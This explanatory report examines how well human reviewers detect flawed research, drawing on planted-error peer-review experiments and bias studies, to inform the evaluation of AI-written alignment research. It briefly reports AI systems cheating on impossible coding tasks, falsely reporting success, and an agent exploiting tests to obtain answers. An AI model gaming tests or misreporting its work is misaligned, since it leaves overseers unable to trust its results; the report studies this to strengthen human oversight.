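# How well human judges distinguish correct research from persuasive research

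## What it means for a judge to track correctness

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. AI systems now do a growing part of this research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some human supervision. A research agent, an AI system that takes such steps with little human help, can produce a finished study with a question, a method, numbers and a conclusion. Someone must then accept or reject the study, usually without having watched the work and perhaps knowing less about the topic than the agent does. Experimenters can measure how often people make this decision correctly, and did so with human-written papers long before AI systems wrote any.

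Plans to automate alignment research depend on that decision at every stage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a version in which today's agents help show that the next, more capable generation is safe, that generation does the same for its successor, and people delegate more of the work each time. The paper argues that this plan could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. Alignment researchers can't count on later work to correct a wrongly accepted result, as researchers in most sciences can, because one wrong approval could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Studies are also becoming cheap to produce. After nine copies of Claude did 800 hours of alignment research for about $18,000, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concluded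 that the core bottleneck could become evaluating research rather than generating ideas.

### Correct, persuasive, important, well written

In this report, a study is correct if its main claims are true and its evidence supports them as strongly as its authors say. It is persuasive if it leads a reader to accept those claims. Its importance is how much the claims would matter if they were true, and the quality of its writing is how easily a reader can follow them. The decision to accept or reject a study should depend on its correctness, but a reader forms an impression of all four qualities at once.

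A link blog by skybrian gives an example of work that was persuasive but wrong. It quotes a mathematician who had read through an AI-written PDF without noticing any problems. An AI system then produced a counterexample. The PDF had described a standard construction incorrectly, and the mathematician admitted missing the error.

Research can be correct but unpersuasive. An example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. The proof is correct, but nobody could be convinced by reading it, because it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certificate that followed a day later from the Lean and Mathlib communities, relies on machine checks of the proof.

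A result can also be correct without being important. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had accepted since the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community project to produce such a proof, compiled the code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

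In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made their research agents write a short paper about each training method before trying it, with an abstract, a motivation and at least five references. They also had an AI monitor compare each paper with the code and reject the method if the code differed materially from the description. This check makes sense only because an agent can clearly describe a method other than the one it implemented.

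Persuasiveness can still be some evidence of correctness. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK's AI Security Institute notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence. Human authors who write carefully are probably somewhat more likely to do careful research. How much a judge can rely on this link is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for non-human authors.

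### Scoring a judge

To test whether a judge's approval tracks correctness, an experimenter needs to score the judge's verdicts against a ground truth, which is an answer fixed independently of the judge. If the experimenter instead scores a referee against the journal's final decision, and the editor mostly followed the referee, the referee will look excellent regardless of the papers' merits.

The detection rate is the share of flaws, or of flawed papers, that a judge identifies. These two rates can differ widely. A referee who finds two of a paper's nine flaws and rejects it has caught the paper but detected only 22% of the flaws. Another referee may reject a flawed paper because of something that was fine, which counts as catching the paper but detects none of its flaws. A false approval is flawed work that a judge passes as sound. Many papers call this a false positive, but in others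 a false positive is a sound paper wrongly judged flawed. An experimenter has to count both false approvals and wrongly rejected sound papers, because a judge who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate for flawed papers.

Reliability is how far independent judges of the same work agree with one another, and validity is how far a judge's verdicts agree with the ground truth. Measuring reliability requires only a second judge, not the ground truth, but low reliability limits validity. If two judges give opposite verdicts on 30 of 100 papers, one of them is wrong on each of those 30, so at least one judge is wrong on 15 or more. High reliability does not guarantee high validity, because two referees who both reward confident prose may agree on every paper and approve every bad one that is confidently written.

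### Where the ground truth comes from

The surest way to know that a paper contains an error is to insert one, such as a miscalculated result, and researchers do this in planted-error experiments to see which judges find it. The experiment shows whether a judge found that flaw, but not whether the rest of the paper is correct, so when a judge objects to something else, the experimenters need to do more work to tell a false alarm from a real discovery. Experimenters can also plant only the errors they think of. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes that people would not. Their example is an agent that builds a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A judge's detection rate on human-style errors may be a poor guide to how often the judge would catch errors like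 that one.

The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) uses "reproduction" to mean running the same analysis on the same data. If this doesn't yield the reported numbers, something is wrong in the paper or in the files its authors shared. If it does, that shows only that the numbers follow from the data, because an unsuitable analysis gives the same misleading result when it is repeated. Reanalysis goes a little further by applying a different reasonable analysis to the same data, which tests whether the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. Both need the data, which researchers often can't get. SCORE, a project in which 865 researchers examined the credibility of social and behavioural science, could obtain data for only 24% of the 600 papers it assessed for this purpose, according to the Center for Open Science's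 *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

Replication tests the same claim on new data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) warns against treating a successful replication as proof that the original result was correct, or a single failed one as proof that it was wrong. If both teams used the same faulty questionnaire, for example, both may find an effect that doesn't exist. A replication may fail because the second team didn't control a variable that mattered, because the effect varies with the setting, or by chance. A replication large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time will still miss it one time in five.

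Whether a replication succeeded also depends on how success is defined. One common rule requires statistical significance in both studies, which means a p-value (the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no effect) of 0.05 or less. The National Academies give the example of a study with p = 0.049 and a repeat with p = 0.051, which fails by this rule. A repeat with p = 0.03 would have succeeded, even though its result might lie further from the original. The choice of rule can greatly change the replication rate for a whole field. In one set of 100 psychology studies, 36% of the replications were significant, but a reanalysis that checked whether the original effect sizes fell within a 95% interval found that 77% replicated. SCORE's replication team reported 13 measures of success because, as *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026) notes, researchers have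 not agreed on a best one. An experimenter who scores judges against replication results is therefore measuring their agreement with a convention as well as with the facts, and a judge could do well by one convention and badly by another.

A computer-checked proof comes closest to certainty. If the checker accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the checker has a bug. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's own checker, and Lean now comes with four additional checkers. The larger problem is that the formal statement may not match the claim a reader cares about. In *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) gave an automated prover 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. The prover produced a machine-verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal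 statements matched the problem.

The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis certifies that experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly that statement, and several checkers had accepted the raw proof. These checks are worth the trouble when a claim allows them. Epoch AI requires formal proofs in a benchmark of open mathematical problems because checking answers by computation can pass wrong solutions and fail right ones. However, most claims in alignment research are not theorems.

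The remaining option is to withhold from the judge an answer that somebody already has. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that experimenters either ask non-experts a question that an expert can settle, using the expert's answer as ground truth, or use finished research whose results came out too late to be in an AI system's training data. The expert may be mistaken, and questions with known answers always differ somewhat from the ones for which judges are needed.

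Researchers who test methods instead of judges do something similar with hidden test data, and their results show that a correct score on one dataset may not indicate how well a method works elsewhere. In Anthropic's experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it reached its full potential. The best method scored 0.97 on the agents' own dataset. On data the agents had not seen, it scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. When Anthropic tried it in its production training system, it made no statistically significant difference. The 0.97 was accurate, but a reader who took it to show that the method works in general would have gone well beyond the evidence. The answers also have to stay hidden. On one coding task, an agent found that it could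 get the right answers by running the code against some tests, and Anthropic disqualified the entry.

Some research has no ground truth of any of these kinds. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) says there is no verifiable signal of what counts as progress in conceptual alignment research, the work of deciding what developers should aim for and how to measure it. Experimenters can still test people on related problems that do have answers, but someone then has to judge how well the results carry over.

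### A hundred papers

Suppose a judge receives 100 papers, 30 of them flawed. The judge catches 60% of the flawed papers and wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented but not unrealistic.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| Rejected | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

This judge clearly beats chance. Rejecting 32 papers at random would leave about 20 flawed papers approved, while the judge approves 12. Those 12 make up about 18% of the 68 approved papers, a figure that is easy to confuse with the 40% of flawed papers that the judge approves. Anyone who plans to build on the approved papers needs the 18%, because it is the share of them that are flawed. Raw accuracy is less helpful than it looks, because the judge assesses 74 of the 100 papers correctly and a person who approved them all unread would get 70 right.

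The 18% depends heavily on how many of the 100 papers were flawed to begin with. The judge approves 40% of flawed papers and 80% of sound ones, so approval halves the odds that a paper is flawed, whatever those odds were. Here the odds start at 30 to 70 and end at 12 to 56. If 60 of the 100 papers were flawed, the same judge would approve 24 flawed papers and 32 sound ones, and 43% of the approved papers would be flawed. With 80 flawed papers, the share would be two thirds. Even if the judge caught 90% of those 80 flawed papers and still approved 80% of the sound ones, a third of the approved papers would be flawed.

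Nobody knows how much AI-written alignment research is flawed, and the share surely varies with the difficulty of the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those tasks are extreme by design, but the results suggest that reviewers should not assume flawed work is rare on hard problems.

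The judge's 60% detection rate can change, just as the number of flawed papers can change from 30. The rate depends on the judge and the mix of errors, and training an author to win approval could reduce the errors that judges catch while leaving the ones they miss. If the detection rate fell to 20%, flawed and sound papers would have the same chance of approval, and the verdict would carry no information about which papers are sound.

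## Reading a paper for errors

The simplest check on a study is to give the finished paper to someone who knows the field and ask what is wrong with it. Medical journals have tested this unusually well, because their editors can plant errors in a paper and send it to the people who review real submissions.

### The BMJ trial

For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They recruited 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, and randomly assigned them to a day of face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Everyone was to review the first paper before any training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months later. The reviewers knew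 the papers were part of a study. Two researchers who did not know the reviewers' groups counted the planted major errors each review mentioned.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Dropout may partly explain the slight rise, since the reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than the others (2.11 against 2.67). Reviews in the trial took just under two hours on average, according to the meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, so haste does not obviously explain the low rates. The papers also required no specialist medical knowledge, because the team had chosen topics that matter in every branch of medicine, such as medical records.

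In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers may have caught it most often because randomisation is among the first things people learn to check in a trial report, and the methods section describes it in one place. They were especially likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study, perhaps because finding these requires comparing the paper with something outside it.

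Training helped a little. The table gives the average number of major errors that each group found afterwards.

| | No training | Self-taught package | Face-to-face training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

On the second paper, the trained groups found 0.8 to 1.0 more errors than the untrained group. On the third, the advantage was 0.5 to 0.7 errors, which was not statistically significant after the team adjusted for the reviewers' starting performance and for multiple comparisons. However, Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports a difference of 0.55 errors (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90) from one trial with 418 reviewers. Its averages (3.25 and 2.7) match those for the BMJ's third paper with the two training groups combined. Training may therefore have a lasting benefit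 of about half an error, but even the best group missed more than five of the nine errors in the third paper.

### Other journals, and errors nobody planted

An earlier experiment with a different paper gave a result similar to the BMJ's. Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' identities nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number significantly. Reviewers in one group did not know they were taking part in a study, and they did no better or worse than the rest, which suggests that the artificial setting did not cause the low numbers.

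For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, published the same year, Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who reviewed it, 68% did not notice that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. This is more worrying than missing a detail of method, because readers most need reviewers to check whether the results support the conclusions.

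Planted errors might be harder or easier to find than real ones. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* by using a published paper on stem-cell treatment for heart failure that contained dozens of contradictions. That paper gave an impossible figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, in which each patient makes up 0.5%. It reported a fall from 1546 to 1539 as a change of −29.3. Patients who had died or dropped out reappeared for later examinations. The team asked 260 readers to check the tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true.

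On average, the readers found 4.7% of the 39 discrepancies, and 62% of them found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the most commonly noticed discrepancy. Nobody noticed that the numbers implied a patient with a negative score on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

This rate is much lower than the BMJ's, but the readers were also different. Half were medical students, and the median reading time was 20 minutes. Readers who took longer or had published more papers did somewhat better, but published researchers who spent at least the median time still found only 11.5%. Only 30% of readers said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables, and many had been reading for the conclusions instead. That habit probably works well when papers are honest and careful, but it would be a poor way to read a research agent's output, in which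 a fluent argument may be based on inconsistent numbers.

Contradictions of this kind are worth looking for. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones and found a median of four discrepancies per retracted report and zero per unretracted report. A contradiction can come from a harmless mistake, such as an unreported change in the number of patients, but it gives an evaluator a reason to ask for the data.

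### Machine-learning papers

Machine-learning papers resemble empirical alignment research more closely than medical trials do, and researchers have planted errors in many of them since 2025, but these experiments mostly test AI reviewers. *FLAWS* (2025) used people only to confirm that its planted errors were real. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used people for the same purpose. It took experiment designs from published papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. The human validators knew that one design in each pair was flawed and saw the differences highlighted, and the paper warns against reading the results as a measure of unaided human performance.

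*PRISM* (2026) comes closer to measuring a human detection rate. It pooled the flaws that reviews had raised and counted how many of them each review contained. An individual human review contained 31% of the critical flaws and 25% of the minor ones, while the best AI reviewer reached 64% and 47%. The human figure for critical flaws is almost the same as the BMJ's, but *PRISM*'s pool excludes flaws that no reviewer noticed, so the share of all critical flaws that a human review contains could be well below 31%. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers of graduate students' data-analysis projects often overlooked implementation errors and invalid inference methods. The medical experiments therefore remain the best available guide, though an indirect one, to what human readers miss in machine learning research.

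### Do reviewers stop when they have seen enough?

The main objection to all these counts is that a reviewer has no reason to list every error in a hopeless paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a paper with eight planted errors for the BMJ without knowing that it was part of an experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled that she had told the journal the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more, but they did not ask. An experimenter counting errors would have given her at most three out of eight, although her verdict was right. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have done the same.

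Reviewers' recommendations are a fairer test of this objection than the error counts. Rejection was the right recommendation for all three BMJ papers. For the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial recommended it, as did 58% of those who later dropped out. For the second, the figure was 76% among untrained reviewers, 84% after face-to-face training and 92% after the self-taught package. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, 117 of the 203 reviewers recommended rejection. Greenhalgh is partly right, because a reviewer who mentions three of nine errors usually recommends rejection anyway.

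Early stopping cannot explain the rest of the missed errors, because the reviewers who recommended rejection found the most. In the BMJ trial, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. In Baxt's experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions 30%, and those who recommended acceptance 17%. If early stopping were the main reason for low counts, reviewers who rejected a paper would have listed the fewest errors, and those who wanted it revised would have listed the most, since authors cannot fix what nobody mentions. Reviewers who recommended acceptance had not stopped early because the paper was hopeless. They did not see most of the errors, or did not think they mattered.

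None of these experiments included a sound version of the paper, so the rejection rates can't show whether reviewers distinguished sound papers from flawed ones. The self-taught package raised the rejection rate for the second paper by 16 percentage points. Reviewers who used it also found more errors, so they had probably become more perceptive, but they may also have become harsher, in which case they would have rejected more good papers too. Reviewers can also differ in their recommendations without differing in how many errors they find. In Godlee's experiment, those who did not know who wrote the paper had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although they found about as many weaknesses as the others.

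A high rejection rate for papers with nine major errors is also weak evidence of how reviewers would judge papers with one. If we assume, for simplicity, that a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others, the reviewer will miss all nine about 5% of the time but will miss a single error 71% of the time. Schroter and colleagues note that the BMJ would not usually send reviewers papers as poor as these, and a competent research agent's paper might well have one serious flaw in an otherwise careful study. For that paper, the detection rate per error is a much better guide than the rejection rate to whether the reviewer will reach the right verdict.

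Incomplete lists of flaws also matter more when revision is quick. Suppose reviewers reject a paper for three fatal flaws and miss six others. A human team may abandon the paper, but an agent can fix those three within hours and resubmit it with the other six still in place. The revised paper will be harder to reject. An evaluator who plans to send reviews back to an agent should therefore ask reviewers to list every serious flaw they find, and pay them for the extra time.

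### Giving reviewers a specific task

Asking people to look for errors in general achieves little, as the 260 readers of the stem-cell paper showed. Asking them specific questions seems to work better. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module and then assessed one real manuscript with COBPeer, a tool built on the standard checklist for reporting trials. The tool breaks each checklist item into small questions about whether the paper gives a particular piece of information. It also makes the user compare the trial's main outcome with the one registered in advance, because researchers sometimes switch outcomes after seeing the data. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers supplied the ground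 truth.

On average, the novices classified 6.39 of nine areas correctly. The journals' usual reviewers, whose comments the team combined for each manuscript, classified 5.03 correctly. The novices flagged 86% of the incompletely reported items and 61% of the switched outcomes, while the usual reviewers flagged 20% and 11%. But the novices also raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 39% of the completely reported items, compared with 23% for the usual reviewers.

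In the usual reviews, reviewers questioned 20% of the incomplete items and 23% of the complete ones, so their comments gave an editor no information about which items were incomplete. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because nobody had asked them to go through the items, and the team counted any item they did not mention as approved. Chauvin and colleagues also did not randomly assign manuscripts to the two kinds of review, and they tested the training and the tool only together. Above all, the novices were looking for missing information, which is easier to find than a wrong inference, and a paper that reports everything on its checklist can still be wrong.

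The questions probably help only if reviewers must answer them. Cochrane combined two randomised trials, with 421 manuscripts, in which journals only emailed reviewers a reminder to check the items on a reporting checklist. The reminders made little or no difference to how completely the manuscripts reported those items. Complete reporting also depends on authors and editors, so the trials did not directly test whether reviewers detect errors, but they give no reason to expect a reminder to help much.

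For machine-learning experiments, Ebadian and colleagues provide a useful starting list of questions in their classification of flaws:

- Does anything besides the method differ between the conditions?
- Does the metric measure what the paper claims?
- Did one method get more tuning or more information than its rivals?
- Did information from the test data leak into the method?

AI models chose the sound design from a pair more often when they were told that one was flawed and which category the flaw belonged to. It is unknown whether human reviewers would gain as much, although the COBPeer results suggest they might. A list of possible flaws also draws attention away from flaws that are not on it, so at least one reviewer should read the paper without a list.

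Some checks are better given to a separate person. In 1997, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* began sending every original research article to a methodology and statistics reviewer as well as its regular reviewers, as Day, Schriger and colleagues describe in *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review*. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript by a little over half a standard deviation, though this estimate comes from only two randomised trials, which measured manuscript quality rather than errors caught. In *Discrepancy review*, a feasibility study, the TARG Meta-Research Group provided journals with reviewers whose only job was to compare a manuscript with its registration. The same division of labour would suit alignment research whenever an agent has to write down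 its planned analysis before running it.

### Seeding errors to measure the reviewers

An evaluator can also test their own reviewers by mixing papers with planted errors into the reviewers' usual work. This is useful because reviewers differ a great deal in how many errors they find. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, the standard deviation for the first BMJ paper was 1.9 errors. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same independent 29% chance of finding each error. Some of the extra spread may reflect willingness to write long reviews, but part of it is probably skill. An evaluator who knows which reviewers find more errors can give them the most important papers.

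The choice of errors largely determines what such a test measures. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The seven that no AI system caught were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes could therefore overstate how well a reviewer, at least an AI one, finds errors. The errors should also vary in difficulty. The AI reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) generally caught more errors as the errors became more blatant, so a single average can obscure poor performance on the subtle ones. A paper's results can also influence how hard people look for flaws in its methods, so the same error should appear in papers with positive findings and in papers with disappointing ones.

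Someone independent should confirm that each planted error is really an error. Ebadian and colleagues ran several automated checks on every flaw, but still estimate from human validation that only 86% of their items are valid. For most of the items they rejected, the validators agreed that the edit had changed the method but thought the new version might be a legitimate alternative. A reviewer who doesn't flag such an edit hasn't made a mistake. The edits should also be small and well written, so that reviewers can't spot them by their clumsy prose. In *Tampered ML*, the median edit changed 2% of the text.

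The test should include sound, or at least unaltered, papers to identify reviewers who are harsh on every paper. It also needs many planted errors. If a reviewer finds three of ten, the 95% margin on that 30% is roughly 28 percentage points either way, too wide to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. If the reviewer finds 30 of 100, the margin falls to about nine points.

Seeding can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain in a paper. Suppose a reviewer finds six of 20 planted errors and three real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found about 30% of them too, so the paper contains about ten real errors, and about seven remain. If the real errors are harder to find, ten is an underestimate.

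## What sways a reader besides correctness

Reviewers may catch an error in one version of a paper and miss it in another, even when both versions describe the methods identically. To measure such effects, experimenters give each group of readers a different version of a study, changing only one feature, such as the author's name or the direction of the result. If the groups rate the methods differently, the methods can't be the reason, since they are the same in every version.

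### A positive result

Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent reviewers for two orthopaedic journals a report of an invented antibiotics trial. In the trial, every patient received a dose before joint replacement or spine surgery, and half continued the antibiotics for another 24 hours. The report had two versions, one in which a treatment worked better and one in which neither did. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five planted errors.

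Of the reviewers who read the version with a positive outcome, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the other version. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary of the 210 reviews, also reports that reviewers gave the positive version's methods a higher score (8.24 against 7.53) and found fewer of its errors (an average of 0.41 against 0.85).

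The gap in recommendations is defensible, because journals care about importance as well as correctness, and finding a better treatment may matter more than finding no difference. But this does not explain why reviewers preferred one of two identical methods sections, or why their error detection rate was 8% for the positive version and 17% for the other. Most reviewers of each version also approved a paper with five errors, so reviewers were already poor at catching errors, and the positive result made them worse.

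The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. At one journal, 98% of reviewers recommended the version with positive results, and 71% recommended the other. At the second journal, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later experiment in which reviewers for a psychology conference also preferred positive results, but not by a huge margin.

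### Agreement with the reader's views

A positive result is often also the one the reader hoped for. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, separated the two by showing some referees a clear effect in one direction and others an equally clear effect in the opposite direction. He recruited 75 referees from a journal that promoted behaviour modification, which uses rewards to change what people do. Critics had argued that children rewarded for an activity lose interest in it once the rewards stop, and behaviourists mostly denied this.

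In Mahoney's invented experiment, preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. Some referees saw a graph in which these children later showed more interest in the puzzles than other children did. Others saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the rewarded children showed less interest. Still others saw no results. The paper also described dividing eight children into groups of three, a mistake Mahoney had made by accident. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 and the share of referees who noticed the mistake.

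| | Results the referees would welcome | No results | Results they would not welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Noticed the mistake | 25% | 36% | 71% |

Each group had only 12 to 14 referees, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But Emerson and colleagues also found, in a much larger sample, that people who like a result find fewer of the errors in the work behind it.

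Mahoney gave some of the remaining referees a paper with ambiguous data, which its discussion section interpreted as evidence either for or against behaviour modification. Most referees wanted to reject the paper whichever version they saw, and the interpretation made no significant difference to any rating.

Koehler (1993) sent an invented study of extrasensory perception to 195 parapsychologists (38% replied) and 131 sceptics (30% replied). Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, reports that both groups gave higher ratings to results that agreed with their beliefs, the sceptics perhaps slightly more so (p < 0.10). Most of their written comments were negative, and well-designed versions of the study did not get significantly fewer negative comments than poorly designed ones. Koehler saw the same preference among science graduate students. According to *Effect of Belief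 Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning*, he concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly if they agree with its findings, and become sceptical only if they don't. The error counts from the other two experiments fit this explanation well.

Some of this behaviour is rational. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* argues that people should ask for more evidence before believing that an implausible treatment works. A surprising result is also evidence against the study that produced it. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in a hypothesis and thinks a study has an 80% chance of being sound. Suppose also that sound studies give the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. If the study supports the hypothesis, the reader should now think it 87% likely to be sound. If it contradicts the hypothesis, the figure should fall to 59%.

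Two studies with identical methods can therefore deserve different amounts of trust. However, this reasoning applies only to flaws that the reader can't see, such as a mislabelled data file. It doesn't justify overlooking a visible error, such as eight children in groups of three, just because the result is welcome.

### The author's name

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of an author's fame using a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some received a manuscript showing only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither.

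The main comparison uses 313 reviewers whose invitations did not mention an author, so the name could not have influenced their decision to take part. Among them, 65% of those who then saw Inoua's name on the manuscript recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, although the data and conclusions were the same for everyone.

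This experiment used one paper and an extreme contrast between an author with 54,000 citations and one with 42. Nobody knows what the right verdict on the paper was, so the results can't show whether Smith's name led reviewers to approve weak work or Inoua's led them to reject good work. Okike and colleagues (2016) came closer to answering this by sending 119 orthopaedic reviewers a fabricated manuscript with five subtle errors. Reviewers who saw the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons were more likely to accept the manuscript, according to HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts* (2016).

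*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) gives the best-known estimates of how much authors' names and affiliations sway reviewers of ordinary submissions. Each of 500 papers at a computer science conference went to some reviewers who could see the authors' names and some who could not. Among reviewers who saw the names, the odds of a positive recommendation were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university and 2.10 times as high for papers from a top company.

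These estimates are less secure than Huber's, because Tomkins and colleagues could not assign names to papers at random. They adjusted for each paper's quality using scores from reviewers who did not see names, but the scores of two such reviewers correlated at only 0.38. If companies like Google submit better papers, and these noisy scores capture only part of the difference, the rest will appear as favouritism in the analysis. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, used simulations to show that the test could produce false evidence of bias at least half the time under plausible conditions. They do not claim that this happened at the conference.

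Two older experiments that Tomkins and colleagues describe are also reasons for some caution about the effect of prestige. Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. Reviewers rejected eight of the nine that went through full review, often for serious flaws in method. The rejections may reflect inconsistent reviewing more than prestige, because nobody resubmitted papers under the original names for comparison. Blank randomly hid the authors' names on some of 1,498 submissions to an economics journal. Visible names helped authors at mid-tier institutions but made no significant difference for those at the top or the bottom.

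### Equations, neuroscience and length

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. Half of the abstracts had an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) reports that the equation did not impress graduates in mathematics and the sciences, but improved ratings from people with less mathematical training. The participants read only abstracts, so the effect may be weaker when people read a whole paper.

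In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of psychological findings more convincing, an experiment others have since repeated. They asked people to rate good and bad explanations, each with or without neuroscience that added nothing. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* says that the good explanations gave a mechanism and the bad ones only restated the finding. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* reports that the neuroscience improved ratings of the bad explanations among both ordinary volunteers and students of cognitive neuroscience. Experts in the field seemed unaffected.

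This effect has held up, but a meta-analysis of 60 experiments found that it was mild and varied considerably between studies. It was stronger when people rated how satisfied they were with an explanation than when they rated how convincing it was, and the second rating is more relevant to a reviewer. There is little support for a related claim, that a picture of a brain makes the text beside it more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the original study in ten experiments with almost 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original data, the estimated effect was tiny and compatible with zero.

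Adding neuroscience to an explanation also makes it longer, so people may have been responding to length. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports an experiment with 322 people in which length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying.

The best experiment on length used peer reviews rather than papers. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated headings and summaries, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out answers to multiple-choice questions. Then they asked 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference, or supervised their reviewing, to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored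 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Of the separate criteria, coverage gained the most, 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padding covered nothing new. The same bias is likely when evaluators grade human reviewers or AI critics by reading their reports.

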